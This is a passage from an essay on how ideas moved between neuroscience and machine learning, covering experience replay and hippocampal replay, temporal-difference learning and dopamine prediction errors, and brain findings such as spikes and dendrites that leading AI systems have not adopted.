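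The lag for rectification has no obvious starting date. AlexNet came 86 years after Adrian and Zotterman's 1926 recordings of graded firing rates, and 34 years after the 1978 description of simple cells as rectifiers. Fukushima's first network preceded the 1978 description by nine years, giving a lag of −9 years. Engineers had little need for rectifiers until they tried to train deeper networks without pretraining. Unfamiliarity with the biology does not explain either delay before AlexNet, since the neocognitron already contained a rectifier.

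The lag for normalization depends on the year in which it is assessed. In 2013, it could have been put at 20 years from Heeger's theory to general use, or about 30 years from the recordings behind the theory. By 2015, engineers had abandoned local response normalization, and the borrowing might have been judged a failure. By 2017, anyone who accepted Ren and colleagues' argument could have considered it a success again, with a lag of 23 years from the theory to batch normalization, although that method was developed without using the theory.

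A list of lags based on the components of today's leading models would omit local response normalization, even though it is a better-documented transfer from neuroscience than batch normalization or RMSNorm. The list would probably include rectification, but in forms that often allow negative outputs, which a firing threshold rules out. A measure of how long engineers take to use a finding should therefore run from the finding to its first adoption, include adoptions that didn't last, and exclude methods that merely resemble the finding.

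## Hippocampal replay and experience replay

Hassabis and colleagues traced experience replay, in which a system trains again on stored experiences, to theories about the different roles of the hippocampus and cortex in memory. The main theory they cite appeared in 1995, four years after an engineer published the technique, so its publication could not have inspired the technique. But neuroscientists had been discussing something like replay since 1971, and that earlier work could have influenced it.

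### Sleeping rats

In 1971 David Marr, a theorist at Cambridge, published a mathematical theory of the hippocampus based mainly on its anatomy. He proposed that the hippocampus stores events quickly as they happen and later passes them to the cortex, perhaps during sleep. The same year, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported cells in the rat hippocampus that fire mainly when the rat is in one particular place. These place cells eventually gave neuroscientists a way to test Marr's idea. If the cells for one part of a maze fire while the rat is asleep elsewhere, its current position can't explain the activity.

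According to *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel noted in 1978 that place cells fire in short bursts while a rat rests, but a decade passed before anyone connected this with what the rat had done earlier. Constantine Pavlides and Jonathan Winson made the connection in 1989. As *Reactivation, Replay, and Preplay* describes, they found the spot where a cell fired (its place field), then either let the rat run through it or kept the rat out. Cells were more active in later sleep if the rat had visited their place fields.

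This might have been only because recently used cells stay excitable. If the sleeping brain repeats an experience, the same combinations of cells should fire together again. Wilson and McNaughton (1994) tested this by recording from 50 to 100 cells at once in each of three rats while it slept, searched for food and slept again, for about 20 minutes each. They measured how often two cells fired within a tenth of a second of each other, and compared 302 pairs that had overlapping place fields to 2,097 pairs that didn't.

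The overlapping pairs fired together while the rats were running, as expected. They also fired together more in the sleep afterwards than in the sleep before, and the other pairs showed no such increase. Both groups had the same average firing rates, so excitable cells couldn't explain the difference. The effect was strongest during the short bursts and faded with a time constant of about 12 minutes. Wilson and McNaughton interpreted it as support for the theory that the hippocampus plays memories back to the cortex, and cited Marr. They hadn't tested whether the cells fired in the right order, but recordings published in 2001 and 2002 showed that they do.

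### Complementary learning systems

In 1995 McNaughton, Jay McClelland and Randall O'Reilly explained why a brain might need replay, drawing partly on a fault in artificial networks called catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen had trained a network to add one to a number and then to add two, and the second round of training erased most of what the network had learned in the first. This happens because the second round changes weights that the first task also uses, and nothing in it corrects the damage.

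McClelland and his colleagues demonstrated the problem with a network already trained on some facts about plants and animals. When they then trained it only on facts about penguins, it learned them quickly but lost much of what it had learned about other animals. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old ones, it learned the new facts slowly and lost little. They proposed that the brain has two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus stores a new experience at once, then replays it to the cortex many times, mixed with other experiences, so that the cortex can learn it gradually without losing older knowledge.

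The theory combined recordings from rats with a discovery about networks trained by backpropagation, so some of the influence ran from machine learning to neuroscience. Even if experience replay is traced to this theory, its origins are therefore partly in machine learning.

### Dyna and Lin's food-gathering agent

Engineers arrived at replay because trial and error was too slow. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) described Dyna, a design in which an agent learns a model of its surroundings. After each real step, the agent takes several imaginary steps in the model and learns from them as if they were real.

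Sutton tested Dyna in a small maze of 54 squares with a reward only at the exit. With no imaginary steps, the agent learned roughly one more square of the route on each early trip, working back from the exit. With 100 imaginary steps for every real one, it usually found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Hassabis and colleagues attribute Dyna to theories of "mental models" and cite a 1943 book by the psychologist Kenneth Craik. Sutton cited Craik in a 1991 summary, but as one source for what he called an old, commonsense idea. This influence came from psychology and didn't involve any finding about the brain.

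Long-Ji Lin, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, found that an agent could do without the model. The term "experience replay" was in print by 1991, in Lin's *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*. In a fuller account, *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (1992), Lin criticized standard methods for using each experience once and throwing it away, although some experiences are rare and others, such as those that damage a robot, are expensive. Lin's agent kept its last 100 attempts at a task and, after each new attempt, replayed a few of them from the last step to the first.

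The backward order matters because reward usually comes at the end. Suppose a corridor has three squares, A, B and C, and the step from C leads to food worth 1. The agent sets the value of each square to the reward for leaving it plus 0.9 times the value of the next square. All the values start at 0. On its first trip the agent updates A and B before it has found the food, so only C's value changes, to 1. B becomes 0.9 on the second trip and A becomes 0.81 on the third. If the agent replays the first trip backward, it sets C to 1, B to 0.9 and A to 0.81 in a single pass.

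Lin tested experience replay on a simulated creature that had to collect 15 pieces of food on a 25 by 25 grid while avoiding four enemies. The creature learned much faster with replay, but didn't perform significantly better after 300 games. Replay also worked better than practice in a learned model, because the agent needed time to learn the model, and until the model was good enough, its errors hurt the agent's learning. Lin noted that the two methods are closely related, since a collection of past experiences is a kind of model.

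Lin's 1992 paper has about 30 references, and none is to a study of the hippocampus or any other brain experiment. The closest is a chapter on sequential decisions by Barto, Sutton and Christopher Watkins in a book called *Learning and Computational Neuroscience*. Lin could have heard of Marr's theory or Pavlides and Winson's experiment without citing them, but his engineering reasons were enough to lead him to the idea. He also replayed experiences backward, which is further evidence against copying because nobody had yet seen backward replay in an animal. In 2006 David Foster and Matthew Wilson reported that when a rat stops at the end of a track, its place cells often replay the run in reverse. Lin had arrived at backward replay 14 years earlier by thinking about how credit for a reward spreads, so his replay is a case of convergence.

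### The replay buffer in DeepMind's Atari agent

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used Lin's idea to train a convolutional network to play video games from the pixels on the screen. The network estimates how much future reward each possible joystick action will bring. Its memory, the replay buffer, works like this:

1. The agent looks at the last four frames it was shown and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Sometimes it picks at random, in order to explore.
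2. It stores a record of what it saw, what it did, what reward it got and what it saw next. The buffer holds the latest million frames, and new records replace the oldest.
3. It draws 32 records at random from the whole buffer.
4. For each record, it calculates a target, which is the reward plus a slightly reduced version of the network's best estimate for the next situation.
5. It adjusts the weights by gradient descent to bring the network's estimates closer to the targets, then returns to the game.

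If the agent learned from its latest 32 records instead of drawing them at random, the records would cover about two seconds of play and look almost alike. Averaging over a batch is supposed to reduce the random error from individual examples. The average of 32 independent examples has 18% as much random error as a single example, but this rises to 95% if every pair has a correlation of 0.9. Random draws from a long history are much closer to independent.

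Mnih and colleagues also worried about feedback loops. When the network's estimates favor moving left, the agent spends its time on the left of the screen, and its newest data comes almost entirely from there. Training on this data alone can make the estimates swing back and forth or grow without limit. With a large buffer, the network also trains on plenty of older records from the right.

The 2013 agent beat earlier learning programs on six of the seven games tested and an expert human on three. In 2015 DeepMind published an improved version that played 49 games. It had a second safeguard, a separate copy of the network that calculated the targets and was updated only occasionally. DeepMind measured each safeguard's contribution by removing it and comparing the best average scores from training runs of 10 million frames, a fifth of the length of the main runs.

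| Game | Replay and separate copy | Replay only | Separate copy only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 317 | 241 | 10 | 3 |
| Enduro | 1,006 | 831 | 142 | 29 |
| River Raid | 7,447 | 4,103 | 2,868 | 1,453 |
| Seaquest | 2,894 | 823 | 1,003 | 276 |
| Space Invaders | 1,089 | 826 | 373 | 302 |

Removing replay from the full agent cut its score by a factor of 2.6 to 31, depending on the game. This lowered the score more than removing the separate copy of the network did in every game except Seaquest. The agent needed replay, but there were other ways to get varied data. In 2016, another DeepMind team led by Mnih replaced the replay buffer with many copies of the agent playing at the same time, each in a different part of the game. Their method beat the 2015 agent and trained faster.

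### Inspiration that appeared between 2013 and 2015

"Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2013) credits experience replay to Long-Ji Lin alone and cites no neuroscience. "Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning" (2015) calls the same mechanism "biologically inspired" and cites, alongside Lin, the 1995 theory of complementary learning systems and a review of hippocampal reactivation. Both versions sampled uniformly at random from the last million records. The 2015 paper added several authors, including Demis Hassabis and Dharshan Kumaran, who had both studied the hippocampus and later co-wrote the 2017 review "Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence".

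DeepMind could have taken replay from earlier engineering work. Mnih and colleagues named neural fitted Q-learning as perhaps the closest earlier method to their own. It also trained a network repeatedly on stored experiences, and its inventor, Martin Riedmiller, co-wrote the 2013 paper. Hassabis had published research on memory before he co-founded DeepMind, and his interest may well have made replay more attractive to his colleagues. On this evidence, though, the biology looks like a later justification for a method that engineers already had good reasons to use.

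The resemblance is also looser than the review's description of the buffer as "a very primitive hippocampus" implies. Place cells replay a run in order, forward or backward, and much faster than it happened. The Atari agent draws isolated moments at random because successive moments are bad for training. Its buffer fits the theory of complementary learning systems, which requires mixing old and new experiences, better than it fits the recordings from rats. Replay in people may differ from replay in rats. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* describes recordings from human neurons that respond to particular people or things. Their reactivation reflected what had happened but not the order.

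Lin's first paper appeared 20 years after Marr's theory, two years after Pavlides and Winson's finding and three years before Wilson and McNaughton's. These gaps don't measure how long an idea took to reach engineers, because there is no sign that Lin got it from neuroscience. The 22 years from Lin's first paper to the Atari agent were a real delay, but one entirely within machine learning. Lin's networks had 145 inputs, and each of his experiments took two days on a workstation. The Atari network had 28,224 inputs and ran on AlexNet's year-old graphics-card code. Mnih and colleagues cropped the game's screen to a square because that code required it.

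### Choosing what to replay

A network that trains on records drawn at random from a buffer spends much of its time on ones it can learn nothing more from. Tom Schaul and colleagues at DeepMind addressed this in *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) by favoring records with a large prediction error, the gap between the network's estimate and the target. In one version, the chance of drawing a record is proportional to the size of its error raised to the power 0.6, so a record with an error of 8 comes up about 3.5 times as often as one with an error of 1. To keep the frequent records from having too much influence, the network takes smaller learning steps when it trains on them. The agent with prioritized replay did better than the one with random replay on 41 of 49 games.

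Later justification is again the better label for prioritized replay, although studies of rats may have encouraged the work. Schaul and colleagues cited evidence that rats replay rewarded and surprising experiences more often. If this was a transfer, the lag was six years from a 2009 study by Annabelle Singer and Loren Frank. But they also cited prioritized sweeping, a 1993 planning algorithm by Andrew Moore and Christopher Atkeson that updates the situations with the largest expected changes first. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues had already suggested applying this idea to replay, without mentioning rats. The biological match is also inexact, because *Learning offline* (2021) interprets the rat data as a bias toward outcomes that are better than expected, whereas prioritized replay gives equal priority to disappointments of the same size.

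Neuroscientists then borrowed from the engineers. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, a 2018 brain-scanning study, took prioritized sweeping from AI as a hypothesis about which memories people replay. The same year, Mattar and Daw, in *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay*, used the framework of Dyna to calculate which memories would be most useful for an animal to revisit. In their theory, the usefulness of a memory is

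utility = gain × need

Gain is how much extra reward the animal would earn on each future visit to a place if it updated its memory of that place now. Need is how often the animal can expect to be there, with sooner visits counting more. Utility is gain times need, so a memory with a gain of 4 and a need of 0.1 has a utility of 0.4 and should be replayed after one with a gain of 1 and a need of 0.9.

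When a simulated animal finds unexpected food, gain is highest for the step just before the food, then for the step before that, so the best replay sequence runs backward. When the animal is about to set off, need is highest for the places just ahead, so the best sequence runs forward. Rats show both patterns at roughly these moments. Mattar and Daw noted that they had worked out which memories are worth revisiting in principle, but not how a brain could find them efficiently. The influence here clearly ran in reverse, from machine learning to neuroscience, since they used a framework from reinforcement learning to explain neural recordings.

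Part of the theory has since gone back to machine learning. *Improving Experience Replay with Successor Representation* (2021) added the theory's "need" term to prioritized replay, so that an agent gives lower priority to a surprising experience if it is unlikely to meet that situation again. This transfer took only three years, but the theory was itself built from engineers' algorithms.

Neuroscientists still disagree about whether replay serves planning. In some tasks, rats replay routes other than the ones they are about to choose. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* presents a model based on how memories bring back related memories. The model reproduces many of the same findings without assuming that replay improves decisions. Rats' replay during sleep also depends on what they have already replayed while awake. In *The role of experience in prioritizing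 hippocampal replay*, rats ran on two tracks, and the more often a cell took part in replays of one track during the session, the more it took part in replays of that track afterwards. The pattern was significant in 18 of 19 sessions for the first sleep period and 16 of 19 for the second. If replay mainly strengthens memories, brains and machine learning systems use a similar mechanism for partly different purposes, and its presence in the brain is weaker evidence that prioritized replay is the right way to learn from reward.

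## Dopamine and prediction error

The Atari agent learned by comparing each of its estimates of future reward with a slightly later one, a method called temporal-difference learning. The use of this method to explain dopamine neurons is the clearest case of an idea moving from machine learning to neuroscience, but the method drew partly on experiments on how animals learn.

### Light, sound and food

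In a conditioning experiment, an animal learns that one event, such as a light, signals another, such as food. Pairing the two events does not always produce this learning. If a rat already knows that a light signals food, and the experimenter then plays a sound with the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound, even though food follows it every time. Leon Kamin discovered this effect, called blocking, in the late 1960s.

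In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained blocking by proposing that animals learn only when they are surprised. Their rule is

ΔV = α × (λ − total V)

Here V is how strongly a signal predicts the food, total V is the sum for all the signals present, λ is the amount of food that arrives, and α sets the speed of learning. If λ is 1 and α is 0.5, the light's V rises from 0 to 0.5 on the first trial, to 0.75 on the second and eventually to about 1. When the sound later accompanies the light, total V is already about 1, so the difference between λ and total V is close to zero and the sound's V stays near 0.

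The Rescorla-Wagner rule is essentially the one Widrow and Hoff published for ADALINE in 1960, as Sutton and Barto pointed out in 1981. Rescorla and Wagner derived it from animal behavior, without brain recordings. Their rule makes one correction per trial, so it can't explain how an animal knows when food is due. It also can't explain second-order conditioning. If a sound comes before a light that already signals food, animals start to respond to the sound, even if no food follows on those trials.

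### Learning from the next prediction

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, described a rule that solves both problems. His example is a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, the forecaster can raise the prediction for days like Monday without waiting for Saturday.

Temporal-difference learning saves memory and can be more accurate than learning only from the final result. Suppose a game-playing program reaches an unfamiliar position, moves from there to one it usually loses from, and then wins by luck. A program that learned only from the result would rate the unfamiliar position as good, while a temporal-difference program would rate it as bad because it led to a position that usually ends in a loss.

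When the aim is to predict future reward, the prediction error is

δ = r + γ × V(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the system's estimate of future reward from this moment on, V(next) is its estimate one step later, and r is any reward that arrives in between. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. After each step, V(now) changes by α × δ.

Suppose a light comes on and a juice reward of 1 follows two seconds later. The system has a separate value for each of those two seconds. Both values start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 1. The light comes on at an unpredictable time, so the expectation just before it stays at 0.

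| Trial | Error at the light | Error one second later | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 11, no juice | 0.99 | 0.01 | −1.00 |

On the first trial, the juice is completely unexpected, and it raises the value of the one-second interval before it to 0.5. On the second trial, that value produces a positive prediction error one second after the light, which raises the value of the first interval. By the tenth trial, nearly all the error occurs when the light appears. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error at the time it was due is about −1.

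### How much the animals contributed

Sutton credited Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program with the earliest use of the method. The program, which came 13 years before Rescorla and Wagner's rule, adjusted its score for each position toward its score for a later one. It had no fixed score for a won or lost game, so it could satisfy this rule by giving every position the same score. This may explain why it sometimes got worse with practice. Sutton isolated the method from the larger programs that contained it and proved that, in simple cases, it arrives at the right predictions.

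Neuroscientists and psychologists tend to give animal experiments more of the credit. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, wrote that data on animal behavior had originally inspired the temporal-difference algorithm. Gershman checks this by comparing two publications on conditioning by Sutton and Barto, from 1981 and 1990. Both use largely the same experiments, but only the later one has the algorithm in its developed form. He argues that if the data had been a powerful source of inspiration, Sutton and Barto should have found the algorithm in 1981. They found it by slowly working out what problem a learning machine has to solve, and then returned to the animal data.

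Sutton's (1989) description of the later publication fits this account. In an online announcement, he said that it related temporal-difference learning, "as used, for example, in our pole-balancing learning controller", to conditioning in animals. The controller, which learned to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, dated from 1983.

Gershman's chronology is slightly oversimplified. Sutton's 1988 paper lists the 1981 model among earlier proposals to explain conditioning with temporal differences. That model learned from the change in a unit's output from one moment to the next, so a rough version of the idea came from work on conditioning. Barto and Sutton had also begun working together on a project exploring a theory by Harry Klopf, a US Air Force scientist who thought that individual neurons seek some kinds of input and avoid others. The idea therefore owed something to both psychology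 and a theory about the brain, but not to any finding about dopamine.

### Recordings from monkeys

By the 1980s there was good evidence that dopamine was involved in reward. Rats would press a lever to stimulate the pathways of their own dopamine neurons, sometimes choosing this over food, and drugs that block dopamine slowed their learning. Losing dopamine neurons causes the movement problems of Parkinson's disease, but the neurons' firing didn't match the details of an animal's movements.

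Wolfram Schultz, a physiologist at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, recorded from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In an experiment that he and Ranulfo Romo published in 1990, a monkey reached into a covered box that sometimes held a piece of apple on a wire. *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning* (Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, 1996) summarizes the results. More than 80% of the neurons fired briefly when the monkey touched the apple, but not when it moved its arm or touched a bare wire. When the box's door began to open as a signal to reach, 77% of the neurons fired as it opened and no longer responded to the food.

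In a 1992 experiment, a monkey pressed a lever when a light came on and received juice half a second later. Its dopamine neurons responded to the juice at first and to the light after training. If a monkey pressed the wrong lever in a later task and got no juice, a neuron's firing dropped at the moment the juice was due. No other event marked that moment, so the neuron must have received information about when the juice was expected.

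Another result was harder to interpret. In one task, an instruction light showed the monkey which lever to press, and a trigger light signaled when to press it. The neurons responded to the trigger light if the delay between the two lights varied randomly, but not if it was always one second. Juice followed the trigger light in both cases, so the neurons couldn't simply be responding to any signal of reward.

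### Reading the recordings as prediction errors

Montague and colleagues proposed that the neurons represent δ by firing above or below their normal rate. In their simulation, a light came on at step 41 of each trial and a reward arrived at step 54. Over about 60 trials, the largest error moved from the reward to the light. When they withheld the reward, the error fell below zero. They then added a second signal between the light and the reward. The error at that signal disappeared when it came exactly 10 steps after the light, but some remained when the gap varied between 9 and 11 steps, much as in the monkeys.

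They also predicted that if a reward came earlier than usual, the neurons would fire at the new time and pause at the old one. Schultz and colleagues report an experiment in which juice came half a second early or late. The neurons fired at the new time in both cases, but they paused at the usual time only when the juice was late. Later theorists accounted for the missing pause by assuming that an early reward ends the animal's wait, which is reasonable but was not part of the original model.

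The match was still impressive, because Schultz's group had made the main recordings without looking for temporal-difference errors. Starkweather and Uchida, who have recorded from dopamine neurons themselves, describe the theory as "born in computer science" and the match as exceptional.

Engineers already had working systems before the dopamine result. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program used temporal-difference learning to play almost as well as the best human players. The dopamine result may have made engineers more confident in the method, but there is little sign that it changed what they built.

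### From an average to a distribution

The standard algorithm learns only the average of future reward, so it treats a guaranteed reward of 5 the same as an even chance of 0 or 10. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind published an Atari agent that estimated the probability of each of 51 possible reward totals. It still chose the action with the highest average, but it learned to play better than agents that estimated only the average. This approach is called distributional reinforcement learning.

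In a variant from later that year, many predictors learn side by side. One way for a brain to do something similar is for each predictor to learn at different speeds from good and bad surprises. If α⁺ is a predictor's learning rate for positive errors and α⁻ its rate for negative ones, then with an even chance of 0 or 10 it settles at

V = 10 × α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻)

A predictor that learns equally fast from rewards above and below its prediction settles at the average, 5. One that learns three times as fast from rewards above its prediction settles at 7.5, and one that learns three times as fast from rewards below its prediction settles at 2.5. A reward of 6 then produces a negative prediction error in the predictor at 7.5 and positive errors in the other two. Together, the predictors hold information about the whole range of possible rewards.

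Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for this pattern in recordings from single dopamine neurons in mice. They described their account as "inspired by recent artificial intelligence research". In one task, the mice received a drop of liquid in one of seven randomly chosen sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microliters. In the other, three odors signaled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a reward.

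In the first task, Dabney and colleagues measured each neuron's reversal point, the drop size at which its response changes from a decrease in firing to an increase. If all the neurons signaled the same error, their reversal points should have been the same apart from noise. Instead, they differed consistently, and some neurons fired more to drops that made others fire less. Neurons with high reversal points also tended to respond more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones, as the distributional theory requires. In the odor task, some neurons responded to the 50% odor almost as they did to the 90% odor, and others almost as they did to the 10% odor. The researchers also reconstructed the approximate spread of drop sizes from the neurons' responses.

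In 1997, Schultz and colleagues described dopamine neurons as relatively homogeneous. The differences between the cells became interesting only when a theory gave them a purpose. That supports Gershman's view that neuroscientists need a theory before they can see what is in their data. It also makes the evidence from Dabney's group a little weaker than Schultz's, because the group knew what it hoped to find.

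*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* extended the search to another part of the brain, but measured optimism slightly differently. It used each neuron's average response as the zero point instead of its normal firing rate, because many cortical neurons fire more than usual after any signal of reward, even a poor one.

### Several timescales at once

Two studies published in 2025 found further differences between dopamine neurons. Paul Masset and colleagues found that individual neurons in mice discount future rewards at different rates. With a single discount rate, a large delayed reward can have the same value as a small immediate one. If γ, the fraction of its value a reward keeps for each second of delay, is 0.9, a reward of 1 in two seconds is worth 0.81, the same as an immediate reward of 0.81. A second neuron with a γ of 0.5 would value the delayed reward at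 0.25 and the immediate one at 0.81, so the responses of the two neurons together distinguish the rewards. Engineers had already trained agents with several discount factors at once, so the algorithm again preceded the neuroscience finding.

In the other study, Margarida Sousa and colleagues gave mice signals for rewards that differed in both size and delay. They could use the neurons' responses to a signal to reconstruct a map of how large the coming reward might be and when it might arrive. A separate 2025 study from Uchida's laboratory found that two types of cell in the striatum, a major target of dopamine neurons, represent opposite ends of the range of possible rewards. These results describe a much richer signal than the single number Montague and colleagues proposed, but they are still based on the idea of a prediction error.

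### Looking back from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, reject the idea that dopamine signals reward prediction error. They think an animal that gets a reward looks back to see what came before it. If a signal precedes rewards more often than chance would explain, the animal treats the signal as a cause and learns to expect a reward when it appears. On this theory, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

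The forward and backward relationships usually rise and fall together, but one can change without the other. Suppose a mouse hears 100 tones, each followed by sugar water, and also gets 100 drops of sugar water without a tone. A reward follows every tone, but only half of the rewards come after a tone.

Jeong and colleagues designed 11 tests for which they thought the two theories made different predictions, and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The dopamine response grew in every mouse. Under the prediction-error theory, it should have shrunk slightly, because the first drops should be the most surprising and the mice then come to expect sugar in that place. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they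 didn't have to learn that sugar was worth having. The response was also larger after a long wait than after a short one, whereas Jeong and colleagues calculated that a prediction error should do the reverse.

In another test, they permanently lengthened the delay between a tone and the sugar from 3 to 9 seconds. The mice soon learned to lick later. With discounting, the longer delay should have reduced the tone's value, but the dopamine response to the tone hardly changed.

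The prediction-error theory's implications in these experiments depend on how the animal divides up time and which situations it treats as different. For example, when Jeong and colleagues added unsignaled rewards between trials, the response to the tone fell. They note that the theory rules this out only if the model ignores the time between trials. If the model includes that time, the animal comes to expect reward even before the tone, so the tone is less of an improvement. This flexibility helps the theory account for such results, but also makes it harder to refute.

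Lechen Qian and colleagues, including Gershman and Uchida, tested the causal theory directly by giving some mice extra rewards without warning and others the same rewards after a different signal. In both groups, the original signal came before a smaller share of the rewards, so a simple backward-looking theory predicts that the response to that signal will weaken by a similar amount. It weakened more in the mice whose extra rewards came without warning. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* calls their conclusion premature. If the mice treat the two signals as versions of the same thing, a signal still comes before every reward in the second group, and the backward association survives.

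*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart. The amount learned per reward was proportional to the gap, so ten rewards an hour apart would teach a mouse as much as a hundred rewards six minutes apart. The 1988 rule doesn't explain this. A theorist could make the learning rate α proportional to the gap, but would then need to explain why it depends on the gap.

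The dispute is still open. The prediction-error theory explains many more experiments than it struggles with, but Jeong and colleagues say their theory can also reproduce most of the classic results. If they are right, machine learning will still have influenced neuroscience, but by leading neuroscientists to accept an explanation mainly because engineers had supplied it first.

### Nine years and three years

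A reverse lag is the time from an algorithm to its use in explaining the brain. It was nine years from Sutton's 1988 paper to the 1997 paper by Schultz and colleagues, and three years from the 2017 distributional agent to Dabney and colleagues' mouse study. The first lag could easily have been shorter. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski presented an early version of their theory at a conference in 1992, and Montague told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that their study on primates was rejected seven times before it was published in 1996. If the count starts with Samuel's checkers program instead of Sutton's paper, the first lag is 38 years, although Samuel didn't state the method in a form that a neuroscientist could easily have used.

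Both reverse lags are shorter than the 18 years from Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy to the neocognitron, probably because an algorithm is already an exact theory. Neuroscientists can calculate what it would do in an experiment and compare the result with a recording. An engineer who starts from a recording has to guess what the cells are for, invent a method and get it to work. The neuroscientists also already had the data they needed, from Schultz's monkeys and the mice in Uchida's laboratory.

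The same people also often worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Dayan had published proofs about temporal-difference learning by 1992, and Dabney and Munos co-wrote both the 2017 and 2020 papers. Fukushima had no part in Hubel and Wiesel's research and had to learn about their cells from their papers.

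## Findings that machine learning has not taken up

Spikes, dendrites and several other features of the brain have no real counterpart in today's leading AI systems. A history that leaves out such findings makes neuroscience look like a more reliable source of ideas than it has been. A finding counts as unadopted here if neuroscientists have known it for at least twenty years, engineers have built working systems with it, and the leading systems still don't use it. The second condition excludes ideas that nobody has tried, because their absence isn't evidence about their usefulness. Whether a finding meets the third is partly a guess, since some companies don't publish the designs of their best models, but the leading open models use none of the six findings below.

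### Spikes

Adrian and Zotterman's 1926 recordings showed that nerve fibers signal with identical pulses, whereas units in standard artificial neural networks pass each other graded numbers. Spiking neural networks use pulses instead. Each unit has a voltage that rises with input and leaks away over time, and when the voltage crosses a threshold, the unit sends a pulse, called a spike, and resets. A unit that receives no spikes has almost nothing to compute, so neuromorphic chips, which are designed for such networks, can leave most of their circuits idle. Intel's Loihi 2 is one example.

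Spiking units have the same flat slope that kept backpropagation from working on all-or-none units in the 1960s. To get around this, engineers now keep the spikes when the network runs but substitute a smooth curve when they calculate the corrections. With this training, *Stabilizing Direct Training of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reports 95.50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and 69.67% on ImageNet. *Learning Neuron Dynamics within Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reports 70.91% on ImageNet for a network that also learns how its units' voltages behave. An ordinary network with a similar layout gets about 73%. In a more direct comparison, *Biologically Plausible Learning via Bidirectional Spike-Based Distillation* (2025) found that spiking networks trained with backpropagation did worse than ordinary ones on every dataset tested.

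The largest attempts are language models from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *SpikingBrain* (2025) introduced models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe a newer model with 5 billion. They started from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, replaced most of its attention layers with kinds that need less computation, and retrained it. The new model kept more than 95% of Qwen3-4B's average score on general tests.

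They then rounded the units' outputs to whole numbers and wrote each number in binary as a series of spikes over seven time steps. The number 5, for example, is 0000101, so it becomes two spikes and five silent steps. A chip can multiply a weight by 5 by adding the weight to a copy of itself shifted two binary places. This coding lowered performance by 0.69%, and about 64% of the steps were silent. In a simulation, a circuit designed for the spikes used 46.5% less power than one that handled the same 8-bit numbers in the ordinary way.

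These models spike only in a limited sense. Pan and colleagues simplified the neurons' dynamics because conventional spiking neurons suit large-scale training poorly. Graphics chips are fast when they can do many calculations at once, but a neuron's voltage at each moment depends on its voltage the moment before. The large speed gains on long documents come from the attention layers. Because neuromorphic chips are still scarce, Pan and colleagues also made a version without spikes for ordinary graphics chips.

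### Dendrites

An artificial unit adds all its inputs in a single sum, as if a neuron's dendrites, the branches where it collects input, only passed signals along. By 2000 physiologists had good evidence that dendrites do more than that. That year Jackie Schiller and colleagues reported that enough excitation on one thin branch of a cortical neuron can set off a local spike there. These spikes depend on NMDA receptors, as long-term potentiation often does.

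David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how complex a single neuron is in a 2021 study, which Beniaguev (2023) reprints in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*. They fed more than 200 hours of random input to a detailed computer simulation of one large neuron from a rat's cortex, then trained artificial networks to predict its spikes to the millisecond. A network with one hidden unit could predict a simple integrate-and-fire neuron, but the detailed neuron needed a network with five to eight layers. The network they describe most fully had seven hidden layers of 128 channels each and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation, one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

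This result shows that a neuron's behavior is hard to copy. It does not show that the extra complexity is useful, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that a single neuron is equivalent to a deep network. A deep network might also be needed to predict the splashing of a waterfall. The number of layers also depends on how accurate a copy the researchers required.

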